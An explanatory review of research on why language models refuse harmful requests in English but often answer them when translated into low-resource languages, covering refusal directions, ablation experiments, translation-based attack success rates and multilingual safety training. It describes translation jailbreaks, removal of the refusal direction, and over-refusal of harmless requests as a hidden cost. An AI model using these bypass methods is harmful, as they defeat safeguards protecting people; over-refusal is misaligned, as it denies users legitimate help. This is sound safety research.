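When a model answers a harmful request that has been translated, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. Success rates can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have examined models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. If one refusal mechanism serves every language, a model that learned to refuse in English should also refuse in Zulu, and researchers need to explain why it often doesn't. If each language has its own mechanism, developers would have to teach refusal in every language.

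### The refusal direction

A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers, and each list contains 3,584 numbers. Each list specifies a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions, and shifting that point in a particular direction can change what the model does.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. They tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing this direction stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. These results are evidence of how refusal works, but a user with a translation program can't apply either intervention, because both need access to the model's internals.

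To find the direction, researchers average the activations for requests that the model refuses and subtract the average for requests that it answers. The difference, *r*, is the refusal direction. A request's score is its projection on *r*, which measures how far its activations lie in that direction:

score(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *r* / |*r*|

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of activations for request *x*, and |*r*| is the length of *r*. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. Much of what researchers have found fits the simplest picture, in which the model refuses when the score passes a threshold, though real models have no explicit rule of this kind.

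Most studies compare the average for harmful requests with the average for harmless ones, rather than comparing refused requests with answered ones. This matters little in English, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. But if a model answers nearly everything in Tajik, the difference between the two averages may reflect the subject of the requests more than refusal.

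Suppose each list had only two numbers and the threshold were 6. If refused English requests average (7, 9) and answered ones average (1, 1), then *r* is (6, 8) and its length is 10. A request's score is therefore 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second.

| Requests | Average activations | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (7, 9) | 11.4 | Refused |
| English, harmless | (1, 1) | 1.4 | Answered |
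| Translated, harmful | (3, 4) | 5.0 | Answered |
| Translated, harmless | (0, 1) | 0.8 | Answered |

If individual requests stay close to these averages, a threshold of 3 would perfectly separate the translated harmful requests from the harmless ones. The model's activations therefore detect the harm, but the model answers both kinds of request because neither reaches 6. If the translated harmful requests had scored 0.9 instead, the score would hardly have distinguished them from harmless ones, and the model would have failed to refuse them because it had not detected the harm.

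Researchers often measure this kind of separation with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the score above which the model refuses, so a model that refuses nothing can still have an AUC of 1.

Models seem to represent harm and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a different direction for each. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction could make it treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing whether the model represented the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation and describes training that ties the two directions together. So if adding the refusal direction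 makes a model refuse in some language, this shows that the model can refuse in that language, but not that it had represented the requests as harmful.

### Directions that transfer between languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether the refusal direction is the same in 14 languages. They used Google Translate to translate English requests into the other 13. Three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) answered at most 10% of the harmful requests in English but between 57% and 83% in Yoruba. Llama also answered 29% in Korean and 25% in Japanese, neither of which is a low-resource language.

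The researchers then computed the refusal direction from English requests alone and removed it while the models handled requests in the other languages. The models answered many more harmful requests in every language. Gemma's rate in Yoruba, already 57%, rose to 87%. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well as the English one. Adding a direction cut the rate to near zero in most languages, but Gemma's rate in Yoruba only fell from 58% to 28%.

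If these models had separate mechanisms for English and Thai, removing the English direction would have left their refusals in Thai largely intact. The result is therefore strong evidence of a shared mechanism, but only for what Wang and colleagues call safety-aligned languages, those in which a model already refuses reliably. It does not show that English training makes models refuse reliably in languages where they don't already do so. It also does not show that the models learned to refuse Thai requests from English examples, since training on refusals in both languages could also have produced one direction for both.

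Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to weaker separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which rises towards a maximum of 1 as two groups of points become more compact and farther apart. For Llama, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.24 in Thai and 0.22 in German. The harmful requests that the models answered lay between the refused requests and the harmless ones, as one would expect if they had fallen short of a threshold for refusal.

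But weak separation can't be the whole explanation. Llama's silhouette score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, although the model answered 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba requests formed compact groups that were still poorly separated. Another possibility, as in the toy example, is that the groups were distinct enough but the harmful one lay below the threshold.

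### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that test, so Ivanova repeated it on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, as released and after each intervention.

| Intervention | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
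| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English direction added | – | about 1% | about 41% | about 43% |
| English direction removed | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian direction removed | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir direction removed | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik direction removed | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Adding the English direction made the model refuse nearly all the Belarusian requests but only a little over half of those in Bashkir and Tajik. Removing the direction reduced refusals of Tajik requests from 8% to less than 1%, so even the few refusals in Tajik depended mostly on the same direction as in English.

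The transfer was much weaker the other way. Removing the Bashkir direction hardly affected refusal in English, and in Bashkir the model refused more requests afterwards. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language. That conclusion is too strong for Tajik, since removing its direction eliminated more than 60% of the refusals in Belarusian. The Tajik direction evidently contained part of the shared signal, perhaps mixed with much that had nothing to do with refusal. The estimate was probably poor because there were so few refused Tajik requests to average.

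Ivanova might also have found more transfer in Bashkir and Tajik by testing at other layers. All the directions came from layer 30, which suits English and Belarusian, but the Bashkir signal matched the English one best around layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik signal around layers 20 to 25.

These results cover one model, and no native speaker checked the translations. Ivanova, who knows Russian, Turkish and Farsi, reviewed them and was least confident about Bashkir.

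### How much of the English signal remains

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured the signal without altering it. They built a test set called LoDNA in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English requests and also wrote a localised version of each. For each language, the researchers subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They then calculated how much of the English difference remained:

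retained share = (*r*<sub>language</sub> · *r*<sub>English</sub>) / (*r*<sub>English</sub> · *r*<sub>English</sub>)

In the toy example, the difference for the translated requests is (3, 4) − (0, 1), or (3, 3). Its dot product with (6, 8) is 42, and (6, 8) has a dot product of 100 with itself, so the retained share is 42%.

The real shares were much lower. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the literal translations retained less than 10% of the English signal in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and 27% in the other, Llama in Swahili. In six of the 12 the share was negative, meaning the harmful requests lay slightly further from English refusals than the harmless ones did. Localising the requests changed the shares by only a few percentage points.

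Oppong and colleagues take this as evidence against a universal representation of harm. But their harmless and harmful requests came from different datasets, and the harmless datasets also varied by language. The measured differences therefore include style and topic contrasts that may not match between English and Hausa, which could lower the retained share even if a model treated harm identically in both. The published shares also come from a single layer, so they might miss a signal that peaks in another layer, as Ivanova found in Bashkir.

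The measure can be partly checked against other researchers' refusal counts. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* covers two of the same models with different requests. Llama refused 39% of the harmful requests in Swahili, where it had retained 27% of the signal, and only 10% in Amharic, where its retained share was −7%. This fits the idea that a weaker signal leads to fewer refusals. But Qwen refused 23% of the harmful requests in Swahili despite a retained share of −1%, so a share near zero evidently doesn't mean that a model never refuses.

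Oppong and colleagues argue that models often understand a request but fail to connect it to refusal. Their main example is a coherent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request. However, the native speaker noted that Mistral's Swahili answers showed a limited understanding, so the example is less clear than they suggest.

### Harm that the model detects but doesn't act on

*Minionese* tries to distinguish failures to detect a harmful request from failures to refuse it. It pairs 385 harmful requests from AdvBench with harmless ones of the same structure and length, translates them with Google, and tests three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The test set also includes requests altered in other ways, but only the results for plain translation matter here.

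Llama failed to refuse about 8% of the harmful requests in the highest resource tier and more than 70% in the two lowest. The rates were 97% in Zulu, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba. The researchers report that all three models change sharply between the second tier (Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese) and the third (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili). Their percentages for that change appear to combine plain translation with the other alterations. With plain translation alone, rates within the third tier varied widely. Llama's was only 15% in Hindi, while Qwen's and Aya's were about 95% in Swahili. The sharp change may therefore be partly due to how the languages were divided into tiers.

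*Minionese* also counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success. Its check for incoherent answers is based on their language, characters and length, so a fluent but irrelevant reply passes. Llama's 100% success rate in Yoruba therefore shows that it never refused, but doesn't show how many of its answers were dangerous.

To test whether the models detected harmful requests, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using only a model's activations. In the top three tiers, the probes' AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward, even in languages where the models answered most of the harmful requests. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell towards 0.5, which is chance, in the late layers. Apparently, the models distinguished harmful requests in most languages but didn't refuse them, and lost the distinction in some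 of the lowest-resource languages.

The direction in the activations that distinguishes harm also differed between languages. It lay 40 to 65 degrees from the English direction in high-resource languages, and nearly at right angles to it in the lowest-resource tier. A signal at 60 degrees has half its strength along the English direction, but a signal at 85 degrees has only 9%. A model could therefore represent harm quite strongly in Zulu and still barely activate a mechanism that responds to the English direction.

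But a probe can find information that a model never uses. The researchers trained theirs on labelled requests in each language, so a high AUC shows that harmful requests can be detected from the activations, not that the model treats them as harmful.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* has somewhat stronger evidence, because it computes one direction from ten high-resource languages and applies it unchanged to 13 others. The three models tested refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages, mostly with an AUC above 0.85, but the harmful requests scored lower than in the high-resource languages, as in the toy example.

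The researchers then adjusted a classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, and used it to decide when to add the direction. Refusals of harmful requests rose to 67%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from about 10% to 13%. The activations must therefore have contained enough information to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even though the models' refusals had not reflected it.

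A low score doesn't fully explain why the models still answered some requests with the direction added. For Gemma, the classifier had mistaken 94% of these requests for harmless, but for Qwen it had correctly labelled 68% as harmful. Either the researchers added too little of the direction, or something between the refusal signal and the model's choice of words also worked badly in those languages.

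### Easy and hard comparisons

These results depend on which harmless requests the researchers chose. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes in English and applied them to nine other languages. One test compared harmful requests with ordinary instructions on unrelated subjects. The other compared them with harmless requests worded like harmful ones, as when someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program. The table gives the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B.

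| Language | Unrelated harmless requests | Similar harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

With unrelated instructions, a probe can do well by detecting subject matter, style or length. Request length alone gave an AUC of 0.69 in that test, compared with 0.53 in the harder one. In the harder test, where wording no longer revealed the answer, the probe did little better than guessing in Amharic. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed nearly the same pattern.

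Bad translation seems unlikely to explain all of the differences between languages. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about equally well when Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by no more than 0.04 in the other two. The way a model splits text into tokens may matter more. Qwen needed about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, which could spread the meaning across many tokens. But Hindi needed slightly more tokens than Amharic and did far better, and nine languages are too few to separate these effects.

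Balani and Panda reject the conclusion that models represent harm intact in low-resource languages and merely fail to act on it. Their evidence does count against the representation being intact. But users who translate refused requests often send plainly harmful ones, like those in AdvBench, and a crude signal of harm might be enough to justify refusing these. If the model has that signal and answers anyway, it has still detected the harm and failed to act on it. However, a model that refused whenever the signal appeared would also turn away many people who ask harmless questions that sound dangerous in Amharic.

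### A shared mechanism that translation may not trigger

Evidence from activations suggests that the mechanism for refusing is fairly general across languages, but that its trigger is less so. Once triggered, the mechanism can produce a refusal in German, Thai or Belarusian, and sometimes in Tajik. However, a harmful request in Tajik triggers it much less often than the same request in English.

Wang and colleagues found a universal refusal direction, while Oppong and colleagues found almost no English signal in Hausa, because they tested different things. Wang's result comes mainly from languages in which requests already trigger refusals, and from tests that remove or add the direction artificially. Oppong's result concerns how strongly requests activate the direction by themselves, in languages where they seldom do. Ivanova found both patterns in one model, where the English direction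 controlled most of the refusals in Tajik but Tajik requests rarely produced any. *Minionese* adds that a weak response can have different causes, because some requests register as harmful but stay below the threshold, while others hardly register at all.

Other evidence suggests that the mechanism is only partly shared. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified individual units that mattered for refusal in two open models, then disabled those that English shared with each of several other languages. The rate of harmful answers in those languages rose by 6 to 12 percentage points, while disabling the same number of random units changed it by less than 1.5 points. Disabling all the safety units found for a language, including those not shared with English, raised the rate by an average of 26 to 37 points. That average also covers English and involves more units,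 so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they don't support the paper's claim that the other languages depend strictly on English for refusal.

### What small open models can show about leading ones

These tests require access to a model's parameters, so almost all of the evidence comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial models of 2026 and have probably had less training in languages such as Yoruba. The results show that one refusal mechanism can serve many languages and still fail to activate in some of them, but not that this happens in GPT-6 or Claude.

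Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion parameters, so larger models may well have one too, but a Zulu request may not trigger it. A larger model that represents Zulu more like English should give a harmful Zulu request a score closer to that of the English original. If so, its refusals would extend to Zulu without any Zulu safety data. But even among the small models, size explains little of the difference in refusal rates. Gemma-2-9B refused 70% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 29% and Llama-3.1-8B 33%.

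This account also doesn't explain the results for Grok and DeepSeek, for which English was usually the least safe of the ten languages tested. If developers teach refusal mainly in English, and translated requests only trigger it more weakly, English should be the safest language. None of these studies examined either model's activations.

Outsiders can test a closed model by asking it to label a translated request as harmful or harmless, and separately submitting the request itself. If the model labels the request harmful but answers it anyway, it can recognise the harm in that language, and its refusal has failed at a later step. If it labels the request harmless, it may have misunderstood the language or received a bad translation. This test locates the failure less precisely than one on activations, because a model may judge a request differently when asked to classify it than when asked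 to answer it.

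## Whether training can make refusals consistent across languages

If a harmful request in Yoruba triggers a model's refusal mechanism too weakly, more training might strengthen the response, but it is unclear how much of that training has to be in Yoruba. Developers have plenty of English refusals and can translate them by machine, but the translations are worst in the languages where they are most needed. Researchers have therefore tried training models on English examples alone, or on a few translations with the model's own behaviour in English as a guide.

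### An early attempt with Llama 2

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) first measured the gap in GPT-4, using nine languages that a large translation project had classified as high-resource and nine it had classified as low-resource. Of the relevant answers, at most 2% were harmful in each high-resource language, compared with 25% to 38% in the low-resource ones, which included Hausa, Igbo and Maori. Between 65% and 82% of GPT-4's answers were relevant in the low-resource languages, compared with at least 98% in the high-resource ones.

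The researchers then took a small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and no safety training, and trained it on safety examples in five high-resource and five low-resource languages, in equal amounts. They produced these examples by machine-translating an English set. They also tested the chat version that Meta, the model's developer, had trained.

| Training | Harmful answers, high-resource | Harmful answers, low-resource |
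|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised tuning in ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before training, high-resource and low-resource languages differed by only 3 points. Supervised tuning improved both but widened the gap to 13 points, because it worked twice as well in the high-resource languages. Reinforcement learning undid part of the improvement. It relied on a second model to pick the better of two answers, and in the low-resource languages that model was right 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. Training on a single low-resource language didn't help even in that language.

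Shen and colleagues traced the problem to pretraining, arguing that a model trained on little Igbo text can't learn much from Igbo safety examples. To test this, they repeated the supervised tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. The rate of harmful answers was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13 points. This is weak evidence that a lack of pretraining text caused the gap.

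Bad translation could also explain the result. The training sets were the same size, but the Kamba and Igbo examples were probably worse than the French ones, because the same small translation program produced them all. Training on garbled refusals would do little good even if the model had been pretrained on a lot of Igbo. Later experiments on newer models achieved much larger improvements in low-resource languages, so the Llama 2 result doesn't show that training must fail in those languages.

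### English-only training on two sizes of model

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tests most directly whether English examples are enough. It introduces RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a compliant answer. A language model wrote the requests separately in each language from the same list of crimes, and worded some requests to make refusal less likely. The training set has 2,889 examples per language and the test set has 1,400.

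The study classes English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. This is a loose use of "low-resource", since Joshi and colleagues put Polish in the same class as Russian and Korean. Results for Polish or Czech are a poor guide to results for Zulu or Hmong.

The researchers started from versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, whose refusal direction had already been removed. These versions gave harmful answers to about 60% and 68% of the test requests, so any refusals after training would mostly come from that training. They then used preference training, marking the refusal as the better answer, with four mixes of languages.

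| Model and training | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 | 2.02% | 18.49% | 1.61% | 4.42% |
| Refusal direction removed | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
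| All 12 languages (balanced) | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |

According to the abstract, training only in English is "insufficient to ensure cross-lingual safety". The 70B model's results fit this. Its success rate in the low-resource languages was 9.06% after English-only training, nearly 12 times the 0.77% after balanced training. Most of the 9.06% comes from Slovenian (19.8%) and Slovak (13.5%); the rate in Polish was only 2.1%.

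For the 8B model, English-only training left a rate of 3.29%, against 5.98% for balanced training. Over all 12 languages, the balanced mix had the highest rate of the four training mixes, although the paper's text describes it as the best for both models.

The amount of data also complicates the comparison. The balanced mix contains 12 times as many examples as the English-only one, so the 70B model may have improved because it was trained on more refusals rather than more languages. The high-resource mix is some evidence against this, since it has six times as many examples as the English-only mix but still left 11.1% in Slovenian, compared with 1.5% for the balanced mix. A cleaner test would compare the balanced mix with an equally large set of English examples.

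Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language alone, with equal amounts of data. Surprisingly, in seven of the 11 other languages, training in English left a lower rate than training in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Latvian training transferred poorly to English, where it left a rate of 35%. Ivanova similarly found that the English refusal direction worked much better in Tajik than the Tajik one did in English.

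But the 8B model may have reached its low rates partly by getting worse at the other languages. After English-only training, it replied in Slovak to only 23% of the Slovak requests and in Czech to 41% of the Czech ones, whereas the 70B model almost always replied in the language of the request. On harmless tasks such as rephrasing a sentence, a judge scored the 8B model's answers in the low-resource languages at 1.14 for correctness, on a scale whose minimum is 1, compared with 2.67 for the original model. The exact values are doubtful, because the test was small and the paper reports several sets of scores under two different measures. But a model that does so badly on simple tasks may also be unable to give a harmful answer that is of any use.

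The difference between the two model sizes could have a related cause. English-only training may have led the small model to treat many requests in other languages as if they were English, while the large model confined more of what it learned to English and languages close to it. The experiment wasn't designed to test this. The paper also gives only one result for each combination of model and mix, so repeating the training might change the figures by a few points.

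### Old refusals or new ones

Both models had learned to refuse before their refusal direction was removed, so the new training may have restored that behaviour rather than taught it from scratch. Removing the direction need not erase a model's ability to recognise harmful requests. If the models could still recognise them in Latvian, a few thousand English examples might have been enough to make them refuse in Latvian again. A model that had never learned to refuse in any language might need far more examples.

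However, training in English did more than restore the 8B model's former behaviour. The original model gave harmful answers to 34.6% of the Latvian requests, and the English-trained one to 6.2%. The 70B model gave harmful answers more often after English-only training (9.06%) than the original did (4.42%), but less often after balanced training (0.77%). The 70B results are compatible with English examples restoring part of what Meta had taught the model, and examples in the other languages adding something new.

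The test also favours any model trained on RefusEU, because the dataset's training and test requests came from the same generator and cover the same crimes. On RTP-LX, a separate test of toxic text, the 8B model's rate in the low-resource languages was 8.8% originally, 2.2% after balanced training and 0.4% after English-only training. The small model therefore did better with English-only training outside RefusEU too, though the same doubts about the model's command of these languages apply.

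### Matching the gap between safe and unsafe answers

Ordinary preference training treats a garbled Swahili example and a perfect English one alike. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, proposed using the model's behaviour in English to decide how strongly it should prefer the safe answer in other languages. Their measure is the reward gap:

reward gap = (1/*m*) log P(safe answer) − (1/*n*) log P(unsafe answer)

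P is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and *m* and *n* are the token counts of the safe and unsafe answers. Dividing by length matters because unsafe answers tend to be longer, and longer text is less probable regardless of content.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. Converted from logarithms, this means the model gave the tokens of the safe answer about 4.9 times the probability of those of the unsafe one in English (in the geometric mean), but only 1.05 times in Swahili, which is almost no difference. In the same sample of 100 requests, the attack success rate was 9% in English and 57% in Swahili. The gap is only loosely related to the success rate, though. Qwen2.5 had a slightly larger gap in Swahili than in Bengali but a much higher success rate (98% against 69%).

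The training, called multilingual reward gap optimisation, has four steps.

1. Take 100 English requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and translate them by machine into six other languages.
2. Record the original model's reward gap for each English example.
3. Adjust the model until the gap for each translated example, multiplied by a constant, is close to the gap for its English original.
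4. Meanwhile, penalise any change in the model's internal activations for the English requests, so that its English doesn't deteriorate.

If the constant is 1, a Swahili gap of 0.05 and an English gap of 1.58 give a penalty of (0.05 − 1.58)², or 2.34. Raising the Swahili gap to 1.0 cuts the penalty to 0.34. Once the gaps match, the penalty is zero and no longer changes them, which should limit the damage from a bad translation.

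With this method, the average attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail fell from 31.9% to 6.0%. Ordinary preference training on the same data lowered it to 14.7%, and the best of the other methods lowered it to 11.5%. Using the gap in Bengali as the target, instead of the gap in English, raised the rate to 58%, so the method depends on a language in which the model is already safe.

Zhao and colleagues' method did less well when Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on the slightly older Llama 3 8B with different training data in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. The model still gave unsafe responses to 11.8% of MultiJail prompts after training with this method, compared with 8.4% after ordinary preference training. Zhao and colleagues had found that their method beat its rivals at every amount of data they tried, so its lead may depend on the model or the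 choice of training requests.

### Learning from the model's own English

Qin and colleagues' own method needs no prepared answers. The same model serves as both teacher and student. For a harmful request in Javanese, the student receives only the Javanese text. The teacher also receives the English original and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Javanese, which makes it more likely to refuse than the student.

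Either the teacher or the student then writes an answer. At each token, training compares the probabilities the teacher and student give to possible next tokens, and adjusts the student towards the teacher. After enough examples, the student should respond to Javanese alone the way the teacher responds with English help.

Most tokens in a refusal have little to do with refusing, so the method gives more weight to those on which the teacher is confident and the student disagrees:

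weight = (teacher's confidence) × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred token)

If the teacher's confidence is 0.9 and the student gives the teacher's preferred token a probability of 20%, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If the student already gives it 95%, the weight is 0.045. The weights are then rescaled to average 1 over the answer.

The researchers trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in those languages and six others. For Llama 3 8B, the average rate on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, it fell from 69.5% to 4.1%.

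Qwen3 8B improved less, from 21.7% to 9.9%, and its attack success rate in Swahili was still 63.8%. But the study counts invalid answers as successful attacks, and 57.1% of the Swahili answers were invalid, while only 6.7% were unsafe. Training had not taught the model to write coherent Swahili, which is a different failure from complying with a harmful request.

The teacher has to stay fixed. When it changed along with the student, Qwen3's average rate rose to 35.5% at the fastest setting, worse than before training. Presumably the student's errors corrupted the teacher, which then passed them back.

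### Training only the shared parts

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, tried to find the parts of a model that produce refusals in several languages and train only those. Their work builds on Zhang, Xie and colleagues' search for individual shared units. For each language, they looked for units that contribute strongly to refusing harmful requests but not to answering harmless ones. They linked units in neighbouring layers if they tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one altered the other. They call the linked units a safety pathway.

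The pathways for English and the other languages partly overlapped. When the researchers neutralised the shared pathways in Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers to translated AdvBench requests rose from 31% to 53%, while neutralising the same number of random pathways had no effect. This is further evidence that the languages partly share a mechanism.

Finally, they trained the model on English refusals and their translations, but changed only the parameters in the English pathway, less than 1% of the total. The table shows their MultiJail result alongside those of the other two methods. The averages cover different sets of languages, so the table is better for seeing how much each method helped than for ranking the methods.

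| Method | Model | Average before | Average after | Swahili before | Swahili after | Trained on Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 6.0% | 37.8% | 10.8% | Yes |
| Self-distillation | Llama 3 8B | 21.2% | 2.0% | 69.5% | 4.1% | No |
| Shared pathways | Llama 3.1 8B | 34.9% | 4.6% | 37.8% | 5.7% | Yes |

The starting rates for the pathway method, and the results for most of the other methods, match those of Zhao and colleagues to the second decimal place. Miao and colleagues seem to have reused those figures instead of rerunning the tests. That would explain why Gemma 2's starting rate in Bengali is 20% in this comparison and 13% in another test in the same paper. A lead of one or two percentage points over another method is therefore little evidence that the pathway method works better.

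The choice of pathways mattered more for some models than for others. On Llama, the average rate was 5.0% after training the identified pathways and 9.0% after training a random set of the same size, so most of the reported improvement came from the training examples. On Gemma 2, the rate was 2.5% with the identified pathways and 9.6% with random ones, but a standard lightweight training method that doesn't search for pathways also reached 2.5%. On Qwen3 8B, the rate was 8.3% with the identified pathways, far lower than with random ones (26.9%) or the standard method (24.9%).

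Training the same pathways with English examples alone worked less well than training them with both English examples and translations. Gemma 2's rate on MultiJail fell from 12.3% to 3.9% with English only and to 2.3% with both, so adding translations made little difference. For Qwen3 the rates were 23.4% with English only and 8.3% with both. As in the RefusEU experiment, English was nearly enough for one model and clearly not enough for another. The two experiments don't support a simple rule about model size, because Gemma 2 and Qwen3 are both small.

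### How refusing everything passes for safety

All the success rates so far come from harmful requests, so they don't show how much of an improvement comes from over-refusal. Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in English, and the same 200 in Swahili. Model A handles both languages well. Model B is identical in English but refuses every request in Swahili, including the harmless ones.

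| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, Swahili | Average | Harmless requests refused, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 5% | 3 of 100 |
| B | 5 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 2.5% | 100 of 100 |

A Swahili speaker can't use Model B at all, even though it is twice as safe as Model A, and perfectly safe in Swahili, when judged only on harmful requests. Only the last column shows this problem, and many studies of training don't report what that column measures.

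RefusEU is open to this objection because the preferred answer in every training example is a refusal, and Krasnodębska and colleagues did not test for over-refusal. In an audit of the German examples, only 57 of 100 rejected answers were dangerous, so the training often favoured a refusal over a harmless reply to a harmful request. The models' scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge barely changed, but a model can do well on such a test and still refuse harmless requests.

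Miao and colleagues tested for over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Refusals fell slightly for Gemma 2 and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3, the model whose safety had depended most on the pathways. They don't report translating XSTest, so these figures may apply only to English, where over-refusal was least likely to be a problem.

### What models lose in ability

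Refusal training can also damage abilities unrelated to safety. The table shows how large the damage can be, using Qin and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B on a multilingual multiple-choice test of knowledge and a set of mathematical word problems in several languages.

| Training | Attack success rate on MultiJail | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 48.2% | 56.0% |
| Supervised tuning | 8.5% | 17.7% | 20.8% |
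| Ordinary preference training | 8.4% | 41.5% | 53.1% |
| Preference training adapted to noisy data | 6.1% | 22.9% | 51.9% |
| Reward gap | 11.8% | 47.9% | 54.3% |
| Self-distillation | 2.0% | 48.2% | 58.1% |

The knowledge test offers four options, so guessing would score 25%. Supervised tuning brought the model below that, which suggests that it often failed to pick an option, perhaps because it had begun to refuse. The reward-gap method looks better on this test than in the comparison of success rates. It left more harmful answers than ordinary preference training but barely lowered the model's test score.

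The same supervised tuning did much less harm to Qwen3, which lost 5 points in knowledge and gained 9 in mathematics, so the damage evidently depends on the model as well as the method. Shortcuts in the training can also do damage. When the researchers showed the self-distillation teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English request, Llama's knowledge score fell from 48.2% to 18.6%. They suspect the student learned to reproduce the refusal without learning when to refuse.

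In the RefusEU experiment, the balanced training mix made the 70B model safest but also made its answers to harmless tasks less correct, especially in low-resource languages. Correctness fell from 4.15 to 3.31 out of 5 in those languages and from 4.53 to 4.32 in high-resource ones.

### Who bears the cost

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured how refusal training affects helpfulness in each language. They compared four open models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B) with versions whose refusal direction had been removed. Each pair answered 300 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. For each language, they used the share of comparisons that the modified version won as the measure of helpfulness lost to refusal training.

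Comparing two versions of one model is a sensible design, because a model's weak Thai affects both versions and mostly cancels out. The measure is harder to interpret, because each version would win half of the comparisons that weren't ties even if refusal training had no effect. A figure of 40% therefore doesn't mean that training spoiled 40% of the answers. The differences between languages are more informative than the figure for any one language.

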